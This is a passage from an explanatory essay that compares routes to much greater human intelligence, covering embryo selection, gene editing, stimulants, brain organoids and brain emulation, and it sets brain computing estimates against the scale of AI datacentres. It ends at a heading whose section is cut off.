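The 19% row roughly matches what is now on the market. In September 2026, the American start-up Nucleus Genomics introduced a model that uses about 7 million variants. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and says it explains about 19% of the variation. Nucleus advertises a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, but that is the gap between the lowest and highest scores. The highest-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average one is 7.2 points.

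The 14% row comes from a critical paper, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which took the figure from a large study of siblings and treated it as the most that any score of this kind could ever explain. That made 6 points the ceiling for ten embryos. Nucleus now says it has passed that ceiling. The quality of the tests may explain this. Much of the data comes from a 13-question test, and a noisy test hides part of any genetic effect. Analysts can correct for the noise, which raises the share explained without making the score any better at ranking embryos. Either way, the dispute is over a point or two, while the same person's IQ score typically changes by about 8 points between two tests a month apart.

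### What parents would get in practice

On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising on behalf of American industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered disease risk, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus will appeal.

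The ruling is compatible with the company's own statistics. If the score explains 19% of the differences in IQ among siblings, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen embryos would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An average gain of several points can therefore be real even though many parents would pick the embryo with the lower IQ.

Even the average gain assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby. Patients typically have about five embryos, and some do not survive storage or fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the scores available in 2016, first estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos. After it accounted for the losses in two groups of real patients, the estimate fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. If the same proportion were lost today, the 7.2-point gain from Nucleus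 would shrink to between 1 and 2 points.

Nobody has checked any of this by testing children whose parents selected them for intelligence. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as experimental and notes that most of the data comes from modelling. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that clinics should not offer it, even for disease, outside supervised research. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) rules out using it for non-medical traits.

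### More embryos, or more generations

Choosing from more embryos increases the expected gain, but each additional embryo adds less. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum essay that favours genetic enhancement, estimates the gain at about 6 points from ten embryos, 10.5 from 100 and 11.5 from 200. It concludes that ordinary embryo selection will never produce superbabies.

Repeating the selection could have a much larger effect. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again. Each cycle would produce a new generation without the 20-odd years of growing up. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen cycles might take about a year and raise a trait by many standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years,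 but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable very large changes.

Scientists can't yet make human eggs and sperm reliably in this way. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on an effective altruism site, cites a median forecast of about 2036 for the first birth from such cells. That forecast is for a single ordinary birth, not one that follows a dozen cycles.

The evidence also doesn't extend to very large gains. Polygenic scores add up small effects within the normal human range. A child 100 points above average would be so far outside that range that nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up, or what else would change.

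### Rewriting genes

Editing could add variants that neither parent has. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in June 2026 scientists edited the DNA of human embryos at the single-cell stage. Every later cell inherits an edit made at this stage, while an edit made later may reach only some of the cells.

Intelligence is hard to raise by gene editing because it depends on many genes that each have a small effect. *embryo editing*, a set of notes, uses a 2015 genetic study in which the strongest variants were worth about half an IQ point each. A gain of 15 points would take about 30 successful edits of that size, and more in practice, because the remaining variants have weaker effects. When the notes were written, the available methods could not safely make more than a few different edits in one embryo.

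Editing also requires knowing which variant to change. Selection can use any variant that tends to appear in people with high scores, even if it has no effect itself and only sits close to the variant that does. Editing such a variant would have no effect. Any edit can also damage DNA elsewhere. No one has measured a gain in human intelligence from gene editing, in embryos or in adults.

Editing adults would be even harder. An edit would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons, which current gene therapies cannot do. Shulman's *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) also stresses the importance of early brain development, which is long over in adults. Editing a gene that guides young neurons to their places, for example, would do little for a 40-year-old.

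### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Stimulants work within hours and millions of people already take them, but their effects on healthy people are small. Roberts and colleagues pooled the controlled trials in 2020 and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved scores on cognitive tests by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, by about 0.1. They found no reliable benefit from amphetamine. On the IQ scale, 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points, but that comparison is generous because the benefits were mainly in memory, attention and self-control rather than general reasoning. The benefits also disappear when the drug wears off. Tired people may well gain more, which is useful on a night shift but doesn't bring them close to superhuman thought.

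The best-known form of electrical stimulation sends a weak current between pads on the scalp. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking. Trials of repeated sessions have sometimes reported better memory, but no form of stimulation has produced a lasting rise in general intelligence. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes the weak-current method as having a good safety record, with some uncertainty about long-term use. It defines enhancement as improving a person's functioning beyond the normal or adding a capability that people normally lack, so safety alone does not make a method an enhancement.

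### Adding brain tissue

A brain organoid is a clump of brain tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that scientists grow from stem cells. Human organoids transplanted into rats have formed working connections with the animals' brains. Nobody has tested whether transplanting one would make a person more intelligent.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares organoids with brain-computer interfaces as ways of competing with AI. In its theoretical model, either addition can increase a person's total processing capacity without limit, given good enough engineering, but the two differ in their other effects on the person.

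Kitamura's objection to interfaces concerns consent. Kitamura assumes that a decision is truly the user's own only if the user's brain does the processing that settles it. The external machine can grow indefinitely, but the brain must still handle whatever passes between them, so the natural brain limits how much an interface user can genuinely approve. Organoid tissue counts as part of the brain in the model, so adding it raises the limit. It also creates a risk to identity, which Kitamura assumes grows with the amount of tissue. Kitamura therefore prefers to combine organoid tissue with an interface, because the hardware can supply part of the capacity and the person then needs less new tissue.

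These conclusions mostly restate the assumptions. Kitamura treats a large mass of new tissue as the user's own brain when deciding who has consented, but also as a threat to the user's identity, and gives no reason for doing both. If the tissue might turn the user into someone else, it is unclear whose consent it provides. The combined approach has a related problem, since increasing the capacity to consent requires more tissue, which adds risk.

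The amount of tissue needed would also grow quickly. In the model, AI's ability rises exponentially and people add just enough capacity to match it. If AI starts out equal to one brain and its ability doubles every year, then after ten years a person relying on tissue alone would need 1,024 brains' worth, weighing about 1.4 tonnes and using about 20 kilowatts. Kitamura leaves the speed of progress to future research, which is a major omission in a plan for keeping up with AI.

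### What a living brain has room for

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A brain with the same design but twice as wide in every direction would have eight times the volume and need about 160 watts, more than the whole resting body uses now. The heart, lungs and digestion would have to supply that power, and the skull would have to grow to fit. Birth already limits the size of a baby's head, though caesarean delivery loosens that limit.

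Signals would also take twice as long to cross the larger brain. Nerve fibres carry them at about half a metre to 120 metres a second. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling the speed of an insulated fibre means roughly doubling its diameter, which quadruples its cross-section. Using the extra volume for faster wiring would leave less room for neurons. Kitamura prefers additions outside the skull partly because the skull would not limit their size, but living tissue there would still need blood, cooling and long connections back to the brain.

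Human brains may still have a great deal of room to improve while running on 20 watts. The most gifted mathematicians have ordinary-sized skulls and eat ordinary amounts of food. Across people, brain volume correlates only weakly with IQ, which suggests that wiring and chemistry matter more. But most of the improvement would have to happen while the brain was forming, so the results would take a long time.

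A child conceived in early 2027 will be 20 in late 2047, and might finish a research degree around 2052. Even if forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are 15 years too early, the child would still be at school when one arrives. Shulman thinks genetic engineering is relevant only to people betting that advanced AI will take a long time. If the route depends on eggs and sperm made from stem cells, and the first birth comes in 2036, the first researchers would be ready around 2061, even without iteration.

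### Smarter people during a halt

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity should be augmenting humans", because smarter people might find a way out of the danger from AI. They do not regard this as a substitute for halting AI research, and they accept that augmented humans would lose a race against AI. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the car long before they could build the horse.

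If AI development halts, enhanced people don't have to match AI's output, only to understand alignment better than today's researchers do before development resumes. They would also start out with human feelings and upbringing, whereas the makers of a very capable AI first have to give it acceptable aims. Small average gains in IQ can matter because they increase the share of very high scorers. If a group's average rises by 7.2 points, the share scoring above 145 grows about fourfold, from 1 in 740 to 1 in 170.

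But embryo selection would add few very high scorers compared with the number already alive. About 100,000 babies a year are born through IVF in the United States. If all of their parents chose from ten embryos and got the full 7.2 points, roughly 450 more children a year would be on course to score above 145. By the same bell curve, the country already has about 450,000 people who would score that high, and very few of them work on alignment. Recruiting a thousandth of them would add as many people as a year of selection by all IVF parents, without the wait for children to grow up.

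The best answer is that alignment may need people more capable than anyone alive, so recruitment would not be enough. That may be true, but the case then depends on iterated selection or heavy editing, which have the longest delays and the least evidence of safety. Governments would have to maintain a halt for 25 to 35 years, while computers presumably got cheaper and a secret project got easier. A pause of two or three years would end long before these children were old enough to help.

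On safety, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reports that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, and that selecting on several traits at once could guard against the exceptions. The critic is less comfortable, because one British study found a correlation of about −0.6 between the direct genetic effects on a child's intelligence and the effects associated with the parents' genes. Genes that seem to help when the child has them often seem to hurt when the parents do. The critic suspects hidden errors in the data rather than a real reversal, but such errors would still make the data a poor basis for a programme lasting several generations. Ordinary selection picks an embryo that the parents might have had anyway, whereas thirty edits, or a dozen laboratory generations, would produce people unlike any whose health doctors have followed into old age.

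The children cannot agree to any of this beforehand. Defenders of selection can reply that it doesn't make any particular child worse off, because if the parents had chosen differently, a brother or sister would exist instead. That reply is fairly strong for selection, but it does not cover editing, since an edit that goes wrong harms the embryo that received it. It also doesn't deal with what happens after birth. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the very first moments of life. (Some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford, as D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes.)

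Children created to rescue humanity from AI would face a much heavier expectation than getting into Harvard. A government could offer them an education and a good job, but it could hardly force them to do alignment research, and some would presumably prefer to do something else, such as play the piano.

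## How large is a datacentre compared with a brain?

The largest AI datacentres now draw more than a gigawatt (a billion watts), enough to run 50 million brains at 20 watts each. Computing is much harder to compare because nobody knows how much of it a brain does, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

### How many operations would match a brain?

Engineers rate chips by how many floating-point operations they can do in a second. One operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Neurons don't do arithmetic this way, so in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software.

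Carlsmith's main estimate starts from synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another:

*operations per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike*

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. On average, each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and a computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of a spike. Multiplying these ranges gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

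Neurons fire less often on average than many older estimates assumed. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain consumes.

The number of operations per spike is less certain. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes a single addition. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 operations to model that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 includes some margin for processes that nobody understands yet.

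A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. A simple model, which adds up incoming signals until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations per second for each neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in all. One team used a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. Such networks can need up to 10¹⁰ operations per second for each neuron, or 10²¹ for the brain. That figure is probably far too high, because a large network can be a wasteful way to imitate something simple. The team was also imitating another computer model, and nobody is sure how well that model matches a living neuron.

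Experts disagree partly about the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some start with a simple model and add detail only when the evidence requires it, while others assume that all the biology matters until somebody shows otherwise. Better experiments would help, but scientists do not know what task most brain circuits perform, so they cannot check whether a simplified version still performs it. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower estimates.

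Other methods give a rough check. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job, scaled it up to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Physics also limits how much the brain can compute. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can do per second. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument persuasive but not conclusive, since some computations can in principle avoid erasing anything.

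Later discussion has not settled on a narrower range. In a comment under *Brain Efficiency*, a forum essay, the essay's author reckons that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of one brain-sized network, at roughly a kilowatt per copy. A gigawatt would then run a million copies, which turns out to be close to what Carlsmith's central figure implies. But this is one person's estimate, and it assumes that programmers already know how the brain's algorithms work. (All of these figures are for matching a brain's abilities. Emulating a particular person's brain in detail could take far more.)

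### What a gigawatt of chips can do

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. In late November 2026, its *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the estimate for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, to 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch's power figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads can add another 20 to 40% at peak. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is much more precise than is usual for brain estimates.

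We can estimate the capacity of a gigawatt of computing hardware from the figures for a single chip. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, lists NVIDIA's GB300 system at 2.12 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment. Each chip has 278 gigabytes of fast memory and can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for modelling synapses.

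- Chips: 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.12 = about 472,000
- Operations: 472,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = about 2.4 × 10²¹ per second
- Memory: 472,000 × 278 gigabytes = about 131 petabytes (131 million gigabytes)

The figure for a real site is nearly the same. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which predates the November revision, put the site at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 946 megawatts, or 2.3 × 10²¹ per gigawatt. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its next-generation Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, so a gigawatt would run 400,000. Together they would do 7 × 10²¹ operations per second, about three times as many, with slightly less memory.

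Dividing a datacentre's computing power by the estimates for one brain gives the number of brain-equivalents. The bottom row uses the level that Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need in order to match a brain.

| Operations per second to match one brain | GB300 site | Rubin site | Power per brain-equivalent (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 240 million | 700 million | 4 watts |
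| 10¹⁵ (central) | 2.4 million | 7 million | 420 watts |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 24,000 | 70,000 | 42 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ (unlikely) | 2.4 | 7 | 420 megawatts |

On the central estimate, the brain does about 20 times as much computing per watt as the chips. On the low estimate, the chips already do about five times as much per watt as the brain. Both comparisons use the chips' peak speeds, and real programs run slower because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

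Comparing energy per completed task may be fairer than comparing energy per operation. A single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For a typical one-kilowatt microwave, that is 10,000 joules, which is about what a brain uses in eight minutes. Many questions would take a person longer than that to answer.

Datacentres are growing so fast that the uncertainty about the brain matters less for forecasts than its size suggests. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, or just under eight years of growth at that rate. But the trend probably can't last that long. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months, and after eight more years at that rate, one site would use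 more electricity than the whole United States does now. The largest site in Epoch's November ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

### Memory runs out before arithmetic does

A single GB300 chip does as many operations per second as five brains, on the central estimate, but its memory is too small to hold the information stored in one brain's synapses. Estimates of how much a synapse stores run from less than one bit to about five. At 4.7 bits each, a figure Carlsmith cites from a study of synapse sizes, a brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take up 59 to 590 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 210 to 2,100 chips.

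The whole gigawatt site could therefore hold about 220 to 2,200 separate brains in fast memory, though it could match 2.4 million in arithmetic. Moravec estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that a brain-equivalent would fit in under 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, which gives a little over 1,000 brains. A practical simulation might need much more memory. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist who simulated a brain-sized network, calculated that the connection strengths alone would fill 10,000 terabytes, and at that size the site would hold 13 brains. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every step.

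The site has enough spare arithmetic to run its 1,000 or so brains faster, but memory speed limits how much faster. Each chip can read 8 terabytes a second, so it can read its full 278 gigabytes about 29 times a second. A synapse that receives one spike a second needs to be read about once a second, so the brains could run at roughly 30 times human speed. At 0.1 spikes a second, they could run at about 300 times human speed. That comes to between 30,000 and 300,000 brain-equivalents, though the real figures would be lower because programmers could not schedule every read perfectly.

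AI companies get around much of this by letting many conversations share one copy of a model, so that each read from memory serves many users. The estimate in *Brain Efficiency* also depends on sharing. Copies of one person could share memory in the same way at first, but each would learn different things, and storing the differences would take more and more space.

### Why raw operations do not measure intelligence

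In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 400 times the central estimate for a brain, yet it was less intelligent than a person. Forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil had used hardware growth to predict when AI would match people, though both recognised that somebody would also have to create the software.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows that computers can be powerful enough to simulate a nervous system long before anyone has written software that does it well. The worm has 302 neurons. Simulating them with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 360 million operations per second, which a phone can easily perform. Scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986. Yet in 2020, when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

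Modern AI systems are created through training, which takes far more computation than running them afterwards. An image-recognition network Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A datacentre with enough chips to run a mind might therefore be much too small to create one.

The brain's total can also be higher than what an AI needs. Carlsmith compares using it as an estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer. A pure AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does, so it could match people at many tasks with much less than one brain-equivalent, though it might need more for others.

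Intelligence also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of brain-equivalents. A stadium of 50,000 people can do a great deal of work, but it isn't a single person with 50,000 times the intelligence. Extra brains help most with work that divides into independent pieces. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand more thinkers may not finish it any sooner, and only faster thinking would help. The gain from combining 2.4 million brain-equivalents into one mind therefore depends a lot on how well the parts work together, which requires them to exchange signals quickly.

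### How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

Nerve signals take roughly 1 to 100 milliseconds to travel between parts of a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it crosses a one-kilometre site in 0.005 milliseconds. Signals can therefore cross a large datacentre far faster than they cross a brain. Switches and queues add delay in a real network, but not enough to change the comparison for a mind that thinks at human speed.

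Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures connectedness by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system takes for one basic step. A signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses a brain's 0.1 metres in a millisecond. A neuron's basic step also takes about a millisecond, so the ratio is about 1. For a one-kilometre datacentre whose chips take two billion steps a second, the ratio is about 10,000. A chip that needed an answer from the far side of the site would run through about 10,000 steps before its request arrived. The ratio rises with the speed of the steps, so the same building is effectively larger for a faster mind.

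The table shows how long each delay would feel to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, an arbitrary figure. The 10-kilometre row is based on Epoch AI's rule of thumb for how close buildings must be to count as one datacentre.

| Extent of the mind | One-way delay in fibre | How it would feel at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 1 km | 5 microseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| A cluster of buildings, 10 km | 50 microseconds | 50 milliseconds |
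| A continent, 4,000 km | 20 milliseconds | 20 seconds |
| The far side of the planet, 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 100 seconds |

If a mind ran at 1,000 times human speed in one building, or even a cluster of buildings, its signal delays would still be within the brain's own range relative to its speed of thought. Distance alone would therefore not stop a datacentre-scale mind from being as unified as a person.

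A mind spread across a continent would have to trade size against speed. If it ran at human speed, the 20-millisecond delay between coasts would be ordinary by the brain's standards. At five times human speed, the delay would feel like 100 milliseconds, the top of the brain's normal range, and at higher speeds the parts on opposite coasts would start to lose coordination. Delay would be less of a problem for a hybrid, because its living half can't speed up. If the hardware were 1,000 kilometres from the owner's head, a signal could go there and back in about 10 milliseconds, plus any delay the network added.

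Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most about 30,000 kilometres across before delays forced it to slow down. Light covers that distance in a tenth of a second, and the human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. In fibre, light covers about 20,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, roughly the distance to the opposite side of the Earth. A single mind could therefore barely span the planet at human speed, and only if its cables ran straight. But short delays alone don't make a mind. Sandberg estimates that the Internet has a ratio of about 3, not much worse than a brain's, and nobody thinks the Internet is a mind.

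A larger or faster mind might cope with internal delays as the brain already does, by dividing its work between fast local systems and slower, higher levels. Sandberg suggests that much bigger minds could add more of these levels. The highest would be very slow but might not notice, just as people don't notice the delays in their own brains.

AI hardware already suits this arrangement. A GB300 chip reads its own memory at 8,000 gigabytes a second and exchanges data with the other 71 chips in its group at 900 and with the rest of the site at about 100. Even the slowest of these links carries far more than the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of a brain. That bundle has some 200 million fibres and carries 2.5 gigabytes a second if each fibre carries 100 bits per second, the generous figure that Zheng and Meister used for the optic nerve. If that is enough to make two halves into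 one person, a lack of bandwidth is unlikely to stop a datacentre from housing a single mind.

Wiring becomes a bigger problem as minds grow. If a mind doubles in width, it has room for eight times as many processors, but each long-distance link must be twice as long, so the links take up 16 times the space. Sandberg analysed a hypothetical computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Almost all of it would be cables, with the processors in a layer about 1,350 metres thick on the surface. The brain has a similar layout, with a thin cortex around a mass of connecting fibres. Another design, a swarm of processors around the Sun, would have average delays of 660 seconds between distant parts.

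Even a mind confined to Earth might not be unified. Suppose it had centres on opposite sides of the planet, each running at 1,000 times human speed. A question and its answer would take at least a fifth of a second, which each centre would experience as more than three minutes. The centres could still share memories and long-term plans, but they would have to make most decisions before hearing from each other, and might well disagree.

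## What would it take for a person to become a datacentre-scale mind?

The hardware for a very large mind more or less exists, but getting a person into it is hard. The three main proposals are to attach hardware to a living brain, replace the brain's neurons a few at a time, or scan a preserved brain and run the result as software. Each depends on a step that nobody can yet perform. Even if one of them worked, the person's mind would start at its ordinary size and would still have to grow to datacentre scale.

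### Three ways in

A hybrid keeps the living brain and adds to it. Surgeons implant an interface that reads and writes across much of the cortex. Software learns what the person's patterns of brain activity mean and responds, at first with facts and calculations and later with suggestions and half-finished plans. The brain comes to rely on it. The person then adds more hardware every year, until nearly all of the thinking happens outside the skull. The missing step is making that hardware part of the person's own thinking, because nobody knows how to write a thought into a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, consider whether the brain might eventually become inessential to such a composite person, and judge the feasibility "ill-defined given current knowledge". Shulman objects instead that, as the AI improved, the combination would soon be basically an AI system.

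In gradual replacement, a microscopic device attaches to a neuron, records its incoming and outgoing signals until it can predict the neuron's responses, and then takes over its connections. Other devices do the same throughout the brain while the person goes about their day. Once only artificial parts remain, engineers can move the information in them to a datacentre. Replacing all 86 billion neurons would take about 2,700 years at one per second, or about 2.7 years at a thousand per second.

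Nobody has yet replaced a single neuron in a human brain with an artificial part that took over all its connections. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that devices for gradually replacing a brain would have to scan living, changing tissue and connect to it seamlessly while it worked. The same devices could also be used to take a brain apart and scan it, which is simpler. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore doubt that gradual replacement would come before this kind of scanning, though people might come to prefer it.

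The scanning route destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it up, photograph it in enough detail to show every synapse, and use software to trace the neurons and produce a connectome. Programmers combine the connectome with rules for how each kind of neuron behaves, connect the model to a simulated body, and run it. They try to enlarge it only after it is running. The main obstacle to the photography is money, but nobody can work out from pictures of a neuron and its synapses exactly how that neuron responds and how it changes with experience.

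### Where emulation stands

Most of the relevant research concerns scanning. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them for the same internal reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

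Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any whole animal, including the worm with 302 neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 302 | Complete | Basic crawling, without learning |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, checking under way | Forecasts of neural activity over 30 seconds |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 (female brain) | Complete | Motion vision, feeding, grooming, steering |
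| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 2% of its neurons fully checked | Some responses in the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 1% checked | Simplified activity, not any particular person's |

In September 2026, researchers added a map of the male fruit fly's neurons to the existing map of the female's. It covers 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. The project took ten years and included 44 person-years of checking the computer's tracing by hand, or roughly half an hour per neuron, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Two days after publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra used the map to steer a virtual fly around Minecraft. Other developers soon used it to play Doom and trade Bitcoin, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026).

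In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind several of these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

A more serious attempt came from the start-up Eon Systems in March. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's boldest description of it, but Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. When the virtual fly tastes sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain for 15 milliseconds.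 It then reads a few of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body for another 15 milliseconds.

The simulated fly finds food, stops to groom itself, and eats. But the engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and a separate program, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The fly's vision has so little effect on its behaviour that Eon Systems calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative". The fly also doesn't learn.

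If a simulated animal walks realistically, that is only weak evidence that its simulated brain is realistic. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) showed this by attaching the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. With an artificial network trained to translate between the two, the combination walked very much like a fly.

Comparing a model's internal activity with a living animal's is a better test. In November, researchers from Janelia, an American institute that helped make the male map, presented a model that links the fly's wiring to its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted it to walk left or right, a group of steering neurons produced patterns like those in living flies, according to 许悦 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. Their earlier model of the fly's visual system passed a similar test. So wiring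 seems to reveal a lot about function, at least in circuits that are much the same in every fly. A person's memories are a harder case because nobody can fill in the gaps by looking at other people.

### What the map leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has. Shape is still a useful clue. In mouse cortex, for example, researchers found that larger synapses are reliably stronger.

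The rules of learning are a bigger gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, calls them the critical uncertainty. To work them out, researchers would need to follow particular synapses for hours or days in an intact brain, but the microscopes that show enough detail work only on dead tissue. Most models therefore keep the connections fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, let alone grow into a larger mind. The memo suggests that if the learning rules were slightly wrong, the person's emotions and personality might gradually change, as they can on long-term medication.

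Mammal brains are also much more expensive to map than fly brains. The best mouse data cover a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 100,000 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only about 1,700 of them. Checking a difficult neuron takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to check.

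Checking every human neuron at $400 each would cost $34 trillion. An AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly makes checking 84 times faster on high-quality images, which would cut the cost to about $410 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. So AI will probably solve the tracing problem, but it will have more trouble with the chemistry and the learning rules, because they require measurements that nobody has made.

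Imaging a whole human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years by the memo's estimate. A newer method swells the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. With faster optics, this method might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the two.

How much of the body to include is also an open question. Some argue that moods, drives and physical skills depend on a particular body. Others reply that people can lose limbs, organs and senses without losing their memories or character. Computing power is not the obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing simulated environment would need only several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would need.

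### Hardware for one emulated person

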